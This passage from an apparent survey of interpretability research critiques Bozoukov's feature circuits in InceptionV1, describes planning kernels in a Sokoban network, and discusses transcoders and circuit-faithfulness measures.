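| mixed4d | Dogs with fluffy white fur; two features for dog legs |

Each of these features gets its largest contributions from the 5×5 branch of its layer. Bozoukov takes this as evidence that branches specialize consistently from layer to layer.

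Bozoukov describes two ways to find such connections, the weight formula and an ablation procedure, but doesn't say which one produced each link. In the ablation procedure, Bozoukov ablates the activation vector most related to a feature, finds the activation vector in the next layer that this affects most, and picks the dictionary feature with the highest cosine similarity to that vector.

This differs from the four-step ablation. Removing a whole activation vector removes all 32 features active at that position, so any of them could have caused the change. The last step may also pick a feature that the ablation did not affect. Suppose the vector in the next layer goes from (10, 2) to (10, 0). The change is entirely in the second channel, but the original vector has a similarity of 0.98 to the direction (1, 0) and only 0.20 to (0, 1). Matching the original vector would pick (1, 0), while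 matching the change would pick (0, 1). Bozoukov doesn't specify which of these the procedure uses.

Cosine similarity also always returns some feature, however weak the connection, and Bozoukov reports no connection strengths. There is no control either. Removing almost anything from a picture of a dog will probably affect something about dogs in the next layer, so the circuit needs to be compared with other features that are equally active at the same position.

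The first link is still plausible. In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues describe channels for left- and right-facing dog heads that combine into a detector for dog heads in any pose. The weights from the two channels are mirror images of each other. If Bozoukov's link works the same way, the feature-to-feature maps from the two mixed4b features should also be mirror images, which would be easy to check.

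The second link is harder to explain because a general animal-face feature alone does not indicate whether the animal is a dog or has white fur, so the mixed4d features must have other important inputs. The face feature may provide context, since legs usually appear below a face. In that case, the map from the face feature to a leg feature should have positive weights mainly in its upper half. Bozoukov also describes the mixed4c feature in two ways, as detecting animal faces and as detecting particular animals near the bottom of the picture, and these descriptions suggest different explanations.

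Bozoukov also suggests that some features in mixed4c are copies of features in mixed4b. A copied feature's map should have one strong peak at the centre. A new feature that mixed4c computes from several parts should have weights spread over the map.

### Planning in the kernels of a Sokoban network

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed recent circuit in a convolutional network, using individual channels instead of dictionary features. It concerns the Sokoban network in which SAE features had detected most concepts no better than single channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers by hand and labelled 75. They call 59 of these path channels because together they hold the network's plan. If a channel for pushing boxes right is active at a square, a box that reaches that square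 will later move right.

The kernels between path channels build the plan one square at a time. Suppose a box is at square 2 of a row and its target is at square 6. The kernels that read the board activate the "right" channel at square 2, where the first push starts, and at square 5, where the last push has to start. Forward extension kernels then activate the channel at square 3, and backward ones activate it at square 4, which completes the path. Other kernels let the path turn by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These turning kernels have smaller weights than the straight ones, so the plan turns mainly when it cannot continue straight.

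Targets and obstacles add negative values, which stop the path from growing past them. The same extension kernels can carry those negative values back along a path that has hit a wall. This erases the path's last few steps and lets another path replace it.

This network avoids some of the difficulties with InceptionV1. The board passes through two convolutions with no ReLU between them, so Taufeeque and colleagues could combine these with the next kernel into a single 9×9 kernel, which is exact except for edge effects. The later layers have nonlinear gates, however, and the clearest pictures of the extension kernels are averages over many kernels, some of which have a shifted or extra square.

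They also tested their interpretation by changing the network. Clearing the stored values of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. Editing the box-movement channels changed the agent's next move as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for editing the directions found by linear probes. For agent movement, the figures were 53.2% for the channels and 20.7% for the probe directions.

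A further test strengthened the extension kernels. If these kernels build the plan, strengthening them should help the network maintain longer paths. Although the network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, multiplying the kernels by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40 × 40 level. One level is a small sample, but the prediction came from reading the weights, and no circuit between SAE features in InceptionV1 has had a comparable test.

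Applying the same method to InceptionV1's channels would be harder, because many of them are polysemantic.

### Transcoders and faithfulness

A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its input. A transcoder could therefore replace the whole computation between two layers, including the 1×1 reduction and its ReLU. For the 5×5 branch of mixed4c, each transcoder feature would take as input a 5×5 neighbourhood of 512 channels, or 12,800 numbers, and contribute to the branch's 64 output channels. The weight from a mixed4b feature to a transcoder feature would then give the exact effect of the first on the second before the transcoder feature's threshold is applied.

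Nobody seems to have published such a transcoder for a convolutional image classifier. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a "CNN-architecture transcoder", but this is an SAE whose encoder reads neighbouring positions. It reconstructs its own input, so it cannot show how one layer computes the next. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses true transcoders trained on ImageNet, but they are for transformers and have 1,024 features active at a time.

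Transcoders may also be less necessary than they seem. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that in the late layers of language models, more than half of the active transcoder features closely match single units of the original network. Transcoders reconstructed activations better, but a pruned set of the original units was a more faithful replacement for the model. This fits the experience with Sokoban, although the networks are very different.

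Faithfulness measures how much of a network's behaviour a circuit reproduces on its own. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, define it as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the class score, $C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. They also measure causality, the average fraction by which the circuit's later features fall when they remove its earlier ones. The table gives their results for a supervised vision transformer, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

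| How they chose the circuit | Faithfulness, % | Causality, % |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features at random | 30.2 | 35.6 |
| SAE features by estimated effect on the class | 64.9 | 46.9 |
| The same, counting only effects through features already in the circuit | 74.2 | 48.6 |
| The same, with less noisy gradients | 94.1 | 54.5 |
| Single units, with the best method | 61.4 | not measured |

The best circuits nearly reproduce the class score, but removing their earlier features lowers the activation of the later ones by only about half, so much of that activation must come from outside the circuit. A circuit can therefore explain a network's answer well without fully explaining the steps in between.

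Bozoukov reports neither measurement, and there seems to be no published faithfulness test of any circuit between SAE features in a convolutional image classifier. A simple test could be run on the mixed4 circuit. Suppose the animal-face feature has an activation of 10 on some image, and 2 when every mixed4b feature is set to its typical value. If restoring only the left- and right-facing features raised it to 4, the circuit's faithfulness for that feature would be (4 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 25%.

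Kim and colleagues use each feature's median activation as its replacement value, while Żukowska and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, take replacement activations from a copy of the image with the object painted over. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared 1,680 circuits found by four automatic methods and showed that the worse of two circuits sometimes scores higher on faithfulness, even when both are the same size and come from the same method. How often this happened depended on how the researchers replaced the rest of the network, so a test on InceptionV1 should use several kinds of replacement and check the circuit's intermediate features as well as its output.
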